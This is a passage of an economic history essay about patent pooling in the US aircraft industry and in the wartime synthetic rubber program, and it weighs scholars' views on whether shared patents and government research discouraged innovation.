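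The patent was due to expire in 1923, but by then the industry no longer needed it. The tariff of September 1922 put a 30 percent duty on imported airplanes, calculated from American production costs instead of the surplus price. It is hard to know whether the surplus would have destroyed the American manufacturers, as they claimed. Some of the importers' plans were flimsy, and the company that had announced the 3,000 airplanes admitted under oath that it had never owned any. But private flyers did lose a source of cheap aircraft.

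### The 1928 agreement and the antitrust suit

The members revised their agreement on 31 December 1928 but kept the exchange of present and future patents and the arbitration board. By 1935 the pool contained 750 patents. Over the previous six years, owners had taken 159 patents to arbitration, and the board had refused payment for 87 and awarded it for 51. Patent owners other than Wright and Curtiss had collected only $360,000 by 1933.

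Bittlingmayer explains that such an agreement has to cover future patents because each member would otherwise have a reason to keep its next valuable invention out of the pool and charge for it while still using everyone else's for free. The exchange would then gradually break down. He explains that engines and instruments were excluded because a single firm often held all the important patents on a part of that kind, so several owners were less likely to block one another.

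On 29 March 1972 the Department of Justice (1972) announced that it was suing the association and twenty present and former members, including Boeing, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas. By then the eight largest aircraft makers, all members, did 88 percent of the industry's work. One of the two main accusations in the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1972) was that the companies had agreed not to compete in research, since any invention one of them patented was open to the rest.

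The other concerned inventors outside the industry. No member could acquire rights to an outsider's patent on terms that kept the other members from getting the same rights. An independent inventor with a better landing gear therefore could not get Boeing and Lockheed to bid against each other for exclusive use of it.

The government asked the court to dissolve the association and make the companies license the pooled patents for free to anyone developing airplane technology. Its lawyers were then hostile to patent pools in general. In 1973 Donald Baker, speaking for the department, described the aircraft agreement as "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". The department also objected to any license that required a company to share patents it acquired later, an objection it had dropped by 1984.

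The companies settled the suit by agreeing to cancel the 1928 agreement and wind up the association, so the government never had to prove at trial that the pool had slowed research. The U.S. District Court, Southern District of New York's *Supplementary Order* (1975), which Judge Morris Lasker signed on 12 November 1975, states that the court entered the final judgment at the same time. Accounts differ on when the pool ended, perhaps because the government filed the suit in 1972 and a legal reporter printed the decree in a volume for 1976.

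### Did free exchange weaken invention?

The government's theory is plausible. A company that must give its rivals an invention for nothing earns less from it, so it has less reason to pay for the research. Floyd Vaughan had already argued in a 1956 treatise on the patent system that the pool avoided patent conflicts but stifled innovation. He pointed to the jet engine, which he credited to an independent inventor, and to the industry's failure to contribute to advances in warplanes. Bittlingmayer replies that engines were outside the pool and that the government directs and pays for much of the research on warplanes.

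Bittlingmayer's own case rests partly on how fiercely the members competed. Douglas built none of the airliners in American fleets in 1932, 93 percent of them in 1944 and 27 percent in 1965. Boeing's share fell from 29 percent in 1935 to less than 1 percent in 1944, then rose to 36 percent in 1965. Companies trying to protect themselves from competition would hardly have chosen an agreement that allowed such swings. A member could still win customers with a better airplane, even if its rivals could copy the patented parts. Glenn Curtiss had expressed a similar view during his fight with the Wrights, writing that it might be best to "let the patents go, and go after the business".

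Bittlingmayer also found that only 121 of the 1,548 patents the Patent Office issued in its aerospace category between 1968 and 1972, or 7.8 percent, were in the pool. He takes this as a sign that the pool did not control invention. But the figure fits the government's theory equally well, because members who had lost the incentive to patent would also have had a small share. The category also includes balloons and missiles, which lowers the percentage for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

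Manufacturers had other ways to profit from a good design, and these changed while the pool existed. Before 1926, the War Department could take one firm's new airplane and order it from a cheaper competitor, whose bid did not have to cover the cost of research. The Air Corps Act of 1926 let officials negotiate with individual manufacturers instead, so the firm that designed an airframe usually built it (VoxEU, *Innovation spillovers and market structure*). *Spillover Effects of IP Protection in the Inter-war Aircraft Industry* (Hanlon and Jaworski, 2019) treats this as a large gain in the designers' property rights. The Act came two years before the revised pool, so it is hard to isolate the pool's effect on what followed.

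Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, finds little evidence that patents of any kind much affected the pace of innovation in commercial aircraft. The cost of flying one seat one mile fell tenfold between 1933 and 1970, and many of the improvements came after an airplane was already in service. Douglas cut the DC-8's operating cost per seat-mile by more than half by lengthening the body to raise seating from 123 to 251 and improving the engines and wings. Companies can rarely patent what they learn from such work, and government programs paid for much of the underlying research. If Mowery is right, sharing patents did little to reduce the members' incentive to invent, and probably brought them little benefit after the first years.

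## 1929–1945: Synthetic rubber, from patent dispute to shared plants

The United States used about 780,000 long tons (2,240 pounds each) of natural rubber in 1941, roughly 70 percent of it for tires. Nearly all of the rubber came by sea from Southeast Asia, and Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off 97 percent of the supply, according to Field's *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* (2023). American companies had some experience with synthetic rubber by then, but they had spent much of the previous two years disputing who had the right to make it.

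### How Standard Oil got the German patents

The key patents came from IG Farben, the German chemical combine. The Standard Oil Company of New Jersey had approached IG Farben in the 1920s because the Germans could make gasoline from coal and Standard expected a gasoline shortage at home, according to *A. Donald Green and Willard C. Asbury* (1985), an interview with two Standard engineers. In agreements of 1927 and 1929, Standard gained control of the process outside Germany. It paid with 546,011 of its own shares, which Solo values at $65 million and PSLC at $35 million. Standard also promised to stay out of chemicals, and IG Farben promised to stay out of oil except in Germany.

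Both partners' businesses included making chemicals from oil, so in 1930 they founded a joint company, Jasco, to develop such processes. The partner that originated a process received a five-eighths share and the other received three-eighths. IG Farben already had Buna S, a rubber suitable for tires. *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*, a 2025 article in American Affairs, dates Buna S to 1929. IG Farben made its main ingredient, butadiene, from coal and limestone, a process the partners treated as outside their agreements. When IG Farben began making butadiene from oil and gas as well, Buna came under Jasco and Standard acquired a minority share in the rubber.

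Standard wanted to sell the rubber to American tire makers. Frank Howard, who ran its research and patent dealings, later wrote that an IG Farben director had suggested selling the rights to the British and Dutch cartel that controlled natural rubber. The cartel would have bought them to protect its prices, and Howard objected.

It is less clear how much know-how came with the patents. Green recalled that he had free access to German laboratories in 1933 and took home notes on ten to fifteen projects. In 1938 and 1939 German experts brought tire-test data and compounding methods to the United States. But by then IG Farben needed the Nazi government's permission for such exchanges, and in 1940 it refused to describe its equipment for making Buna, although Standard was sharing everything about its own rubber, butyl. After the war, the Nuremberg indictment of IG Farben's managers, reproduced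 by the Mazal Library, alleged that the company had never intended to hand over the process. A defense witness, who had an obvious motive to stress cooperation with Standard before an American court, testified that he and his colleagues had informally given Standard "a good deal of information", including how to make tires, and that he had lied about it to the German authorities.

When war began in Europe in September 1939, Howard met an IG Farben representative at The Hague. On paper, Standard took full rights to the joint patents in the United States and the British and French empires, and IG Farben took the rest of the world. In *Standard Oil Co. v. Markham* (1945), a federal court in New York found that the representative had brought signed transfers for most of the patents but not for Buna, and that the two companies had not meant the territorial division to bind them. According to a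 Nuremberg text in the Mazal Library, this court and an appeals court held that the transfers were "sham transactions". If the courts were right, the Buna patents were still partly German property when Standard used them against American competitors.

### The companies at odds, 1940–1941

Standard's first plan, presented in January 1940, was to pool privately through a jointly owned rubber company. Standard would hold 51 percent of the common stock, and the tire makers could buy the rest. It wanted to keep control because the tire makers might use synthetic rubber only as a threat to hold down the price of natural rubber. The Army and Navy Munitions Board offered no money but gave Standard a letter of support, which the company hoped would help against legal attack. Three months later Standard dropped the plan, ostensibly because it might not survive an antitrust suit. It then proposed a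 cross-license under which it would have collected most of the royalties, but abandoned that too.

Two of the four big tire makers, Firestone and U.S. Rubber, took licenses for Buna S. The other two, Goodrich and Goodyear, had developed their own synthetic rubbers, Ameripol and Chemigum. Time magazine reported in 1940 that Goodrich was building a $300,000 plant to make tires that were at least half Ameripol. Standard regarded both Ameripol and Chemigum as versions of Buna N, an oil-resistant relative of Buna S that its patents also covered. In 1941 it served Goodrich and Goodyear with formal notices of infringement while offering them licenses for Buna S.

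Like Wright-Martin in 1917, Standard held patents that everyone else needed. But it also needed the tire makers as customers, and Howard had refused to give Goodyear an exclusive license because he thought it would alienate the other three. Solo thinks the infringement notices and license offers together put enough pressure on Goodrich and Goodyear to get them to accept Buna S, as all four companies eventually did.

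### Why the government's first program stayed small

The fall of France in 1940 persuaded U.S. officials that the country might need a synthetic rubber industry. A government committee asked the interested companies how much capacity they wanted to build, added up the answers and recommended 100,000 tons a year. American Affairs puts the cost of that plan at roughly $100 million.

The money had to come from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), the government's main lending agency. Jesse Jones, a Texas businessman who controlled it as Federal Loan Administrator, doubted that the country needed so much. In November 1940 he asked the companies what they could do for about $30 million, soon reduced to $25 million, and the target fell to 40,000 tons. According to Jones, President Roosevelt thought the wealthy rubber companies should build their own plants.

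In February 1941 Jones suspended even the smaller program, after his deputy estimated that the expected rubber supply would last three years. A month later he offered to finance four pilot plants of 2,500 tons each, but no plants to make butadiene. The companies called this the "shadow plan". Jones returned to 40,000 tons only in May, when William Knudsen, who directed defense production, urged him to build immediately. In September the RFC told Standard to stop engineering work on a butadiene plant in Louisiana. Jones later said the government could buy butadiene elsewhere, but he did not name a supplier. Standard continued the work at its own expense. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, nobody had started building any of the program's butadiene plants.

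Jones had reasons for caution. No American company had made synthetic rubber on a large scale, and the people urging him to pay for it expected to profit from it. Solo concedes that, at the time, it would have been hard to prove that 100,000 tons was a wiser figure than 40,000. Field is much harsher on Jones, partly because he was also slow to buy natural rubber. The Rubber Reserve Company, the RFC subsidiary that bought it, had accumulated 533,344 long tons by the end of 1941, about eight months' supply at that year's rate of use. When a warehouse fire destroyed at least 15,000 tons of rubber that October, Jones reportedly said it was a good thing the government had insured it.

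### The agreement of 19 December 1941

On 19 December 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, Attorney General Francis Biddle approved a plan to exempt the rubber companies from antitrust law so that they could pool their patents. Time reported that all the American owners pooled their patents in Rubber Reserve that day, and gave most of the credit to "nudges from the Department of Justice". The information-sharing agreement covered Standard and the four big tire makers, according to PSLC. American Affairs dates a secret patent agreement between the four tire makers and Rubber Reserve to February 1942, so the companies may have agreed in principle in December and signed further terms later.

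Solo describes an early agreement among the same five companies that appears to be this one. It provided for royalty-free Buna S licenses and set up a committee through which the companies exchanged technical information. Rubber Reserve could pass the information to any other firm that operated a plant for it, if that firm shared its own knowledge in return. The manufacturers' own association had administered the licenses in the aircraft pool, but here a government company did, and it would soon also own the factories and buy their output.

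Rubber Reserve made separate agreements for the other stages of production:

| Subject | Date | Wartime royalty | How companies exchanged information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buna S** | 19 December 1941, later extended to more firms | None | Committee of Standard and the four tire makers |
| **Styrene, the second ingredient** | 4 March 1942 | Up to ⅛ cent per pound | Through one technical adviser |
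| **Compounding, or mixing rubber for use** | 3 July 1942 | None | Technical committee |
| **Butadiene** | 5 September 1942 | Up to ⅛ cent per pound | Mainly through the same adviser |

The government's royalty bill was small. At an eighth of a cent per pound, or $2.80 per long ton, royalties on the 425,360 long tons of butadiene that Field counts up to June 1944 would have been at most about $1.2 million.

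Solo mainly objects to how the companies divided this money. Rubber Reserve paid the royalty to whoever made the butadiene, and that firm then owed a share to any company whose patented process it had used. A company whose plant made 50,000 long tons a year would receive $140,000 annually, and would keep all of it if it used only its own methods. If it adopted a rival's better method, it might owe the rival part or all of that money, while the savings would go to the government, which was already paying the plant's costs. The company was therefore better off ignoring the improvement. It also gained nothing under the agreements from inventing something new, because the royalty stayed the same.

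Edward Weidlein, the technical adviser, was supposed to pass useful information between companies. He also arbitrated the patent disputes and was Rubber Reserve's entire technical staff, a part-time role he held while directing a research institute in Pittsburgh.

Ownership of the German patents remained unsettled. The government's first wartime seizure order covered IG Farben's interest in Jasco and the patents of several related companies, according to the National Archives' *Office of Alien Property Records (RG 131)*. Standard still claimed to own the Buna S patents. In 1943 it gave Rubber Reserve a free license for the life of those patents, with the right to grant perpetual free licenses to any firm that helped the war program and licensed its own patents in return.

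### The antitrust suit against Standard

The Justice Department had encouraged the pool, but it was also pursuing Standard over its arrangements with IG Farben. The suit ended on 25 March 1942 in a consent decree, a settlement that becomes a court order without a trial. According to Green, Howard later said that Standard should not have agreed to the decree.

Thurman Arnold, the antitrust chief, continued the case in public. That month he told a Senate committee under Harry Truman that Standard's cartel with IG Farben had caused the rubber shortage. He also accused Standard of keeping butyl out of the government's program so that it could control the new rubber itself. Standard's executives denied all the accusations.

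Solo does not choose between the two sides, but his evidence counts against Arnold's broadest charge. Standard had been urging the government to consider synthetic rubber since January 1939, when no official was planning for it, and had spent its own money on research. Solo is more worried about the patents that Standard held but did not need. IG Farben had given Standard a process for making butadiene from alcohol, which would have competed with Standard's own product, oil. Standard offered the process to the government in May 1942, royalty-free for the rest of the war, and admitted that it had no commercial experience with it. Solo thinks that merely by holding such patents, Standard may have discouraged other companies from trying similar methods.

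### From butadiene to a tire

Making the wartime rubber, which the government called GR-S, took four steps.

1. **Butadiene.** An oil company removed hydrogen from butylene or butane, gases that come from refineries and natural gas wells, or a chemical company converted alcohol. Butadiene had no other commercial use, so there was no existing production to divert.
2. **Styrene.** Chemical companies already sold it, and expanding its production caused little trouble.
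3. **Polymerization.** A rubber company linked the two kinds of small molecules into long chains, using about three parts butadiene to one part styrene. The tangled chains make the material elastic.
4. **Finished goods.** A tire factory usually blended GR-S with natural rubber and other ingredients, then vulcanized it. In vulcanization, sulfur ties the chains to one another so that the tire keeps its shape under heat and pressure.

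On 26 March 1942 the companies and the government agreed on a common formula, according to the Library of Congress page *The Synthetic Rubber Project*. Under the plan of November 1940, each tire maker would have made whatever rubber it preferred for its own use. After the agreement, they all made Buna S by Standard's recipe and, according to American Affairs, standardized their factory plans to speed up construction. The common recipe did not standardize the source of the butadiene, but it made pooling more useful because an improvement at a Goodyear plant could now be used directly at a Firestone plant.

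### Who owned and ran the plants

Under the 1940 plan, the companies would have paid a quarter of the construction costs. From May 1941 the government paid for everything and owned the plants. Private companies designed and built them, then operated them for their costs plus a fee. American Affairs reports that each operator leased its plant for five years at one dollar a year and sold the output to the government at a negotiated price. The 51 plants financed this way produced about 95 percent of the country's peak wartime output, and the government kept them until well after the war.

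The target rose quickly once the war began, to 400,000 tons a year in January 1942 and about 700,000 in March. When senators asked Jones how officials had arrived at these figures, he said that he had suggested one increase after another and that the War Production Board had approved them. According to Time, he also had to admit that he had signed contracts for less than half of the first 400,000 tons.

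At first the government gave all the polymerization plants to the four big tire makers. In the summer of 1942 it let in General Tire and two cooperatives of smaller rubber firms, with 30,000 tons of capacity each. Companies making butadiene chose their own processes, sometimes badly. Koppers planned to make 40,000 tons a year from benzol, a chemical already in very short supply, and five months later the government canceled Koppers's authorization.

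### Petroleum or alcohol

In April 1942 the planners still expected to make nearly all the butadiene from petroleum and natural gas. The oil companies had an interest in this choice, but Rubber Reserve calculated that large petroleum plants would be 50 percent cheaper than plants using grain alcohol. The explosives industry also needed alcohol, and most of the country's industrial alcohol was made from imported molasses, shipments of which German submarines could stop.

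There was also a case for making butadiene from grain alcohol instead of petroleum. Farmers and the government held more than a billion bushels of surplus wheat, and the whiskey distilleries had idle capacity. Russia, Poland and Germany had already made butadiene from alcohol commercially, whereas Standard was designing its petroleum process from limited laboratory tests. The petroleum process also used butylene, an ingredient of high-octane aviation fuel, so the Army's tires would compete with its airplanes for butylene.

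Senator Guy Gillette of Iowa held hearings at which inventors and distillers complained that Rubber Reserve had turned them away. Gillette's colleagues suspected a plot by the oil companies. Solo instead thinks Rubber Reserve had nobody able to judge a chemical process. When the engineer Eugene Houdry offered a new way to make butadiene from butane, an official suggested that Phillips Petroleum might like to look at it, although Phillips had its own butane process.

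Under pressure from the hearings, the War Production Board found that the country could make 540 million gallons of alcohol a year, instead of the 280 million it had reported. On 24 May it raised the alcohol-based share of GR-S from 40,000 to 220,000 tons. Congress wanted more, and in July it voted to create an independent agency to make rubber from farm and forest products. Roosevelt vetoed the bill.

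The figures in Field's timeline show how the main plants performed. The last column compares their output with what they would have made if they had run at rated capacity from the month they opened.

| Source | Opened | Rated tons a year | Output to June 1944 | Share of rated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alcohol** | February 1943 | 80,000 | 151,190 | 133% |
| **Alcohol** | July 1943 | 80,000 | 95,380 | 119% |
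| **Alcohol** | August 1943 | 60,000 | 74,800 | 136% |
| **Petroleum** | April 1943 | 30,000 | 22,210 | 59% |
| **Petroleum** | May 1943 | 15,000 | 20,600 | 118% |
| **Petroleum** | February 1944 | 100,000 | 18,180 | 44% |
| **Petroleum** | April 1944 | 50,000 | 3,580 | 29% |

The three alcohol plants made three-quarters of all the butadiene produced by June 1944. The two largest petroleum plants had been running for only a few months and were still starting up, so this comparison somewhat understates their capacity. But their late opening was a problem because the Army needed tires in 1943. The petroleum plants were far cheaper to run, and in 1945 their butadiene cost 10.5 cents a pound, compared with 41 cents for butadiene from alcohol. Field argues that the alcohol-based price exaggerates what the country gave up, because the grain was surplus and would otherwise have been worth little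 during the war.

The table also shows that the patent agreement could do little by itself. The companies pooled their patents within two weeks of Pearl Harbor, but the first big butadiene plant did not open for another 14 months.

### The Baruch committee and the rubber director

With his veto of 6 August 1942, Roosevelt appointed the financier Bernard Baruch and two university presidents, the chemist James Conant of Harvard and the physicist Karl Compton of MIT, to review the whole program. They reported in 35 days. They recommended 845,000 tons of annual GR-S capacity and more alcohol plants but decided it was too late to change the basic design. They also asked for nationwide gasoline rationing and a speed limit of 35 miles per hour to reduce tire wear, although the country had plenty of gasoline. A tire lasted about four times as long at 35 miles per hour as at 65.

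The committee criticized officials for not seeking help from the Soviet Union, which had been making synthetic rubber for ten years. In February 1942 the Soviets had offered to exchange experts, blueprints and production data, but Weidlein shelved the offer. He later explained that people in industry were doubtful about it and that accepting it might have made the companies harder to win over. By the time an American mission went to Russia in December, the allies distrusted each other and the Americans had settled their designs. The companies' willingness to pool therefore had limits, which the government was reluctant to test.

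The committee's main administrative recommendation was to put one person in charge. Roosevelt chose William Jeffers, the president of the Union Pacific Railroad, who ordered the speed limit and fought other war programs for scarce construction materials. Jeffers helped to get plants finished, and American Affairs credits his appointment with finally getting the project moving, but others had already chosen the processes, sites and contractors when he took over. By July 1944 his successor thought the work complete enough to recommend abolishing the office.

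### Output and cost

| Year | Capacity planned (tons a year) | Synthetic rubber made | Natural rubber in stock (long tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1941** | 40,000 | 230 tons | 533,344 in December |
| **1942** | 400,000 in January, 845,000 by September | Little; no large butadiene plant was open | 634,152 in April, the peak |
| **1943** | 845,000 | Less than 200,000 tons of GR-S, half the amount planned | Falling |
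| **1944** | 845,000 | 770,000 tons | 93,650 in December |
| **1945** | 845,000 | An annual rate of more than 1 million tons by the end of the war | Critically low |

The capacity figures cover general-purpose rubber, while the output figures for 1941, 1944 and 1945 include specialty rubbers. American Affairs also gives the million tons as actual output in 1945, but this is hard to reconcile with Jones's total of about three billion pounds, or 1.34 million long tons, for the whole war. Subtracting 1944 output from Jones's total leaves less than 600,000 tons for all the other years combined.

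The 51 plants cost about $700 million to build. At the program's peak in 1944 and 1945, running them cost another $2 million a day.

The Library of Congress page claims that by the end of the war the country had spent as much on rubber as on the atomic bomb, and Conversable Economist, an economics blog, repeated the comparison in 2026. The comparison is misleading without saying which costs it includes. Construction alone came to $700 million, about a third of the $2.2 billion spent on the bomb. At $2 million a day, running the plants from January 1944 until Japan's surrender would have cost nearly $1.2 billion more, bringing the total much closer, to about $1.9 billion, before any operating costs from 1943. But that probably overstates the spending for most of 1944, when several plants were not yet open, and it ignores what the government earned by selling the rubber.

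### Did the program end the shortage?

A plaque in Akron, transcribed in HMDB's *United States Synthetic Rubber Program 1939-1945*, praises the companies' "unique spirit of technical cooperation". American Affairs calls the program a triumph. Field argues that historians have "uncritically lionized" it. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026) stresses that the country could have reduced the danger by stockpiling more rubber or stockpiling it earlier.

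His strongest evidence is that the shortage continued after GR-S became plentiful. Factories had to blend it with natural rubber in almost all products, and truck and airplane tires needed natural rubber alone. The experts who advised Baruch's committee had expected natural rubber to make up 10 percent of the total, but by the end of the war it made up about 30 percent. Blends took longer to mill and needed up to a third more labor. In 1944 unusable GR-S piled up while the stock of natural rubber ran down, and in 1945 the War Production Board forecast that an invasion of Japan would exhaust that stock in 1946.

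Field also calculates that an extra 1.34 million long tons of natural rubber, bought before the war, would have replaced everything the synthetic plants made. The government would have needed roughly two more warehouses for each one it had, which would have been far cheaper than 51 chemical plants. This argument is convincing on cost but less so on timing. In 1941 the country imported about 240,000 long tons more than it used. At that rate, the extra stock would have taken more than five years to build up, and rubber keeps for only three to five years. Growers would have had to produce much more, and ships were scarce, though some of the shipping problem was avoidable. Conversable Economist notes that officials sent the rubber through the Panama Canal to New York because this was slightly cheaper than unloading it in San Francisco and using trains, so each ship made fewer trips.

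Field accepts that by March 1942 the country had no alternative to synthetic rubber. By his figures, the peak stock of natural rubber plus all imports from 1942 to 1945 came to at most 1.2 million long tons, and the country used that much rubber of all kinds in 1943 and 1944 alone. Without GR-S, it would have had to cut its use drastically or run out well before the end of the war. His criticism is therefore strongest against the officials who delayed the program and the planners who relied so heavily on petroleum.

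He goes further, arguing that the rubber shortage probably made it impossible to invade France in 1943, as the Allies had first planned. American Affairs also attributes the delay partly to the shortage. But the British welcomed the postponement for their own reasons, and Soviet victories that year made it easier to wait, so more rubber might not have brought the invasion forward.

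## 1942–1955: Joint rubber research and the sale of the plants

The government also paid companies and universities to do research together as part of the rubber program, beginning in 1942. The research continued for about ten years after the war because the government could not easily sell its plants and needed someone to improve them.

### Who got the money and who owned the results

The government had spent $40.9 million on this research by June 1952, according to accounts that Solo reprints. Committees drawn from the companies and universities distributed the money, so the people choosing projects often worked for the organizations paid to carry them out.

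| Recipient | Received by June 1952 (millions) |
|---|---|
| **Copolymer Corporation, a joint company of smaller rubber firms** | $7.3 |
| **U.S. Rubber** | $4.5 |
| **Goodyear** | $3.0 |
| **Firestone** | $3.0 |
| **Goodrich** | $2.5 |
| **Other companies** | $4.1 |
| **Government test laboratory in Akron, run by the University of Akron** | $7.6 |
| **Research at 19 universities** | $5.3 |
| **Institutes, individuals and the National Bureau of Standards** | $3.6 |

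The University of Illinois received about $1.1 million for research, the most of any university. Standard Oil's development company held many of the important patents but received only $1,008, although some of its affiliates were heavily involved.

During the war, companies exchanged results under the patent agreements of 1941 and 1942. Rubber Reserve wanted to keep these agreements after the war, but the companies pressed to end them. Solo presumes the companies wanted to build up their own patents and know-how before the plants were sold. The styrene agreement ended in 1948. Congress ended the exchange on GR-S, and the last day the exchange covered was 31 March 1949, according to a 1950 report by John Steelman, an assistant to President Truman. The agreements on butadiene and butyl ended in 1952.

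Rubber Reserve tried to replace the exchange with research contracts. A company that signed one received a subsidy and, in return, let the government share the company's results on general-purpose rubber with every plant operator for free. The contracts covered even work that the company had paid for itself. Not every operator signed, and the companies and the government disagreed about which projects the contracts covered. Companies also did an unknown amount of private research and kept it secret.

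The companies had little to gain from sharing a discovery. If one of them found a way to make GR-S for one cent a pound less, a plant producing 50,000 long tons a year would save $1.12 million annually. The government would keep all of that saving, because it paid the plant's costs and the company's fee per pound stayed the same. The company's rivals would also learn the method. In return for sharing, the company got its research subsidy and could use its rivals' discoveries.

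### Making GR-S consistent

The wartime researchers mostly worked on making GR-S uniform and easier to process. If a plant let the reaction run until the ingredients were used up, the molecules grew long branches and the rubber turned into a gel. The plants therefore added a mercaptan, a sulfur compound that limits the length of the molecules, and stopped the reaction when it was 72 percent complete.

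Some batches also took much longer than others to start reacting. Chemists at Illinois traced this to differences in the soap that kept the ingredients mixed with water. The rubber's properties depended largely on how much styrene it contained, and William Baker at Bell Telephone Laboratories found a way to measure this from how a solution of the rubber bent light.

Sharing suited this kind of work because all the plants used the same recipe and no company was yet trying to sell a better GR-S than its competitors. *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (De Guzman, 2008) quotes a historian of chemistry who credits the program with perfecting modern styrene-butadiene rubber, as GR-S is now called.

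### Cold rubber

GR-S is more flexible and wears better when made at a lower temperature. Goodrich's research chiefs told Solo that the company had known this before the war and had put nine patents on a complete cold process into the pool. They had suggested making cold rubber from the start, but refrigeration machinery was too scarce. The government's wartime head of rubber research told Solo that another reason was that manufacturers did not want to change their methods again during a crisis.

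Goodrich had a different reason for leaving the process alone after the war. Its managers admitted that they were not interested, because their research contract would have kept them from exploiting any improvement in GR-S for their own benefit.

Meanwhile, American teams had returned from Germany and reported that chemists there had worked out the theory of cold rubber and made it in the laboratory. The government circulated these reports, and Phillips Petroleum followed them up. Phillips made butadiene for the program but did not make GR-S and had no research contract. It hoped to buy plants and enter the rubber business with better technology than the existing operators had. It developed a working process, ran a pilot plant and had the rubber tested. In 1949 the RFC, the lending agency that financed the rubber program, adopted the process and paid for further development.

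In January 1952 President Truman told Congress that cold rubber was better than natural rubber for most tire treads (Truman Library, 1952). Estimates of the extra mileage ranged from 10 to 30 percent, though part of the gain came from improved carbon black, the powder that strengthens tire rubber.

### Oil-extended rubber

Truman's message named one other major advance, the addition of cheap oil to GR-S. It began with a young Goodrich chemist named Pfau. GR-S with very long molecules is strong but too stiff to shape into tires, so the plants used a chemical to keep the molecules shorter, which also made the rubber weaker. Pfau thought the plants could leave the molecules long and soften the rubber with oil instead. The rubber would be stronger, and its raw materials would cost perhaps 20 percent less because oil would replace some of the butadiene and styrene.

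Goodrich's managers were not interested in this either, so Pfau took the idea to General Tire, which had no research contract. General ran a government plant, but it would have had to reveal the process if it had used it there. It therefore worked with Polymer Corporation, which the Canadian government owned, and the two companies brought the rubber to market in 1951.

General tried to sell the process to the RFC without explaining it. The RFC guessed what it was and paid another tire company to develop a rival version. It also argued that General had nothing to patent, because oil was already a familiar way to soften rubber. Solo replies that if the idea was familiar, the government's researchers should have developed it themselves.

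### What came from inside the program

The RFC in 1953 and the National Science Foundation in 1955 both presented cold and oil-extended rubber as the program's main achievements. Solo calls this misleading and traces these and several smaller advances to companies outside the research program:

| Advance | Who developed it | Connection to the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Wartime control of GR-S quality** | University and company laboratories | Inside |
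| **Cold rubber** | German chemists, then Phillips | Outside until 1949, when the RFC took it up |
| **Oil-extended GR-S** | Pfau, General Tire and Polymer | Outside |
| **Mixing carbon black into liquid rubber** | General Tire | Outside |
| **More durable carbon black** | Phillips | Outside |
| **Butyl that withstands cold** | Polymer; Standard Oil also claimed it | Outside |
| **A more efficient butadiene catalyst** | Dow and Polymer | Outside |
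| **Synthetic version of natural rubber** | Goodrich, Firestone and Goodyear, separately | Private work by companies in the program |

The last of these had been the program's most important goal, because heavy truck and aircraft tires still depended on natural rubber from Asia. Within about six months of buying their plants in 1955, the three tire companies each announced that they had made a rubber much like natural rubber. The Justice Department sued Goodrich over its patent, arguing that the company's research contract entitled every buyer of a government plant to use the process for free.

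### The verdicts of Solo and Morris

Solo concludes that the program "never transcended mere routine". The companies could not profit from success and had no competitors to fear, and no official knew enough chemistry to demand results from them. Solo believes government research can succeed, and cites aeronautics and atomic weapons as fields where it had worked. He suggests prizes, or contracts that pay well only if the research succeeds. Morris puts more weight on competition. He concludes that government programs like this one are far better at improving existing products than at creating wholly new ones, and that vigorous competition is the best way to stimulate innovation.

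The history of rubber before 1942 gives Morris some support. De Guzman lists several new rubbers that American companies developed while working separately, including DuPont's neoprene, Standard's butyl, and products from Goodrich and Goodyear. But Buna S came from IG Farben, which had combined most of Germany's large chemical companies, and the theory behind cold rubber was also German. Evidently, a company could invent a new rubber without strong competition at home.

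Solo partly recognizes a weakness in his comparison of companies inside and outside the program. He presumes that the outsiders stayed out because they expected to earn more from their research that way. Companies with promising ideas would have been the most likely to refuse a contract, so they might have invented more than the others under any rules. Solo also notes that Phillips and General made no further important discoveries after joining. That fits his theory, but he had reached his main conclusions by 1951, very soon after they joined, and few companies make two major discoveries in quick succession.

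The synthetic natural rubber is also harder to interpret than he suggests. Judging by the timing of the announcements, the companies probably did much of the work while the government still owned the plants, and kept it secret until they could profit from it. If so, the pool gave them a reason to hide the invention but did not stop them from making it. They had also spent a decade building up their rubber laboratories partly at public expense, which may have helped, though nobody can say how soon they would have succeeded without the program.

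Polymer is the best available test of whether sharing itself discouraged invention. It made butyl under a license that required it to exchange patents and technical information with Standard. It still stopped butyl inner tubes from cracking in the cold, because it sold butyl in Canada and was losing customers. In the United States, Standard ran the butyl plants for a fixed fee. The government sponsored no butyl research, so Standard was free to do its own, yet Solo says the technology stagnated. Truman was more positive in 1952, reporting new uses for butyl and promising tests of butyl tires. Polymer resembled the members of the aircraft pool, who shared their patents but still competed to sell airplanes. The American rubber companies did not sell the GR-S they made, and that probably discouraged invention more than the sharing did.

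### Why the government kept the plants until 1955

In 1946, a government committee proposed selling the plants. It wanted to sell the less efficient ones at whatever price it could get, and to sell the best ones as a group to buyers who would keep making rubber. DuPont bought the neoprene plant, and chemical companies bought four of the five styrene plants, since styrene had many other uses. But hardly anyone wanted to buy the GR-S and butadiene plants. TIME explained in 1953 that natural rubber had become cheap again and that Truman could not get companies to offer anything near a fair price.

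Officials also feared losing the supply of natural rubber again. The Rubber Act of 1948, summarized in the US Code (2011), authorized controls on the use of rubber and provided for maintaining the country's capacity to make it. In January 1950 Truman asked Congress for permission to sell the plants under Steelman's plan, which would have limited how much capacity any one company could buy and offered special terms to small businesses.

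The Korean War began that June. The government reopened its idle plants, and by January 1952 it was making synthetic rubber at a rate of 850,000 tons a year, up from 270,000 two years earlier. Truman then recommended keeping the GR-S plants for another two years. In his message (Truman Library), he argued that the government could run them more efficiently as a single system and that dividing them among several owners might interrupt production.

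### The sale

President Eisenhower came to office in 1953 promising to take the government out of business wherever possible. That August he signed a law that set up a three-man commission to sell the plants. Under the US Code's *Section 1941p*, the commission had to get "full fair value", protect national security and sell enough plants to make at least 500,000 long tons of general-purpose rubber and 43,000 of butyl a year. Sales would take effect unless Congress disapproved them. Buyers had to keep the plants, or equivalent capacity, available for ten years, but Solo thought this clause was weak because it gave an owner six months to restart production, and longer if labor or materials were short, as they would be in a war.

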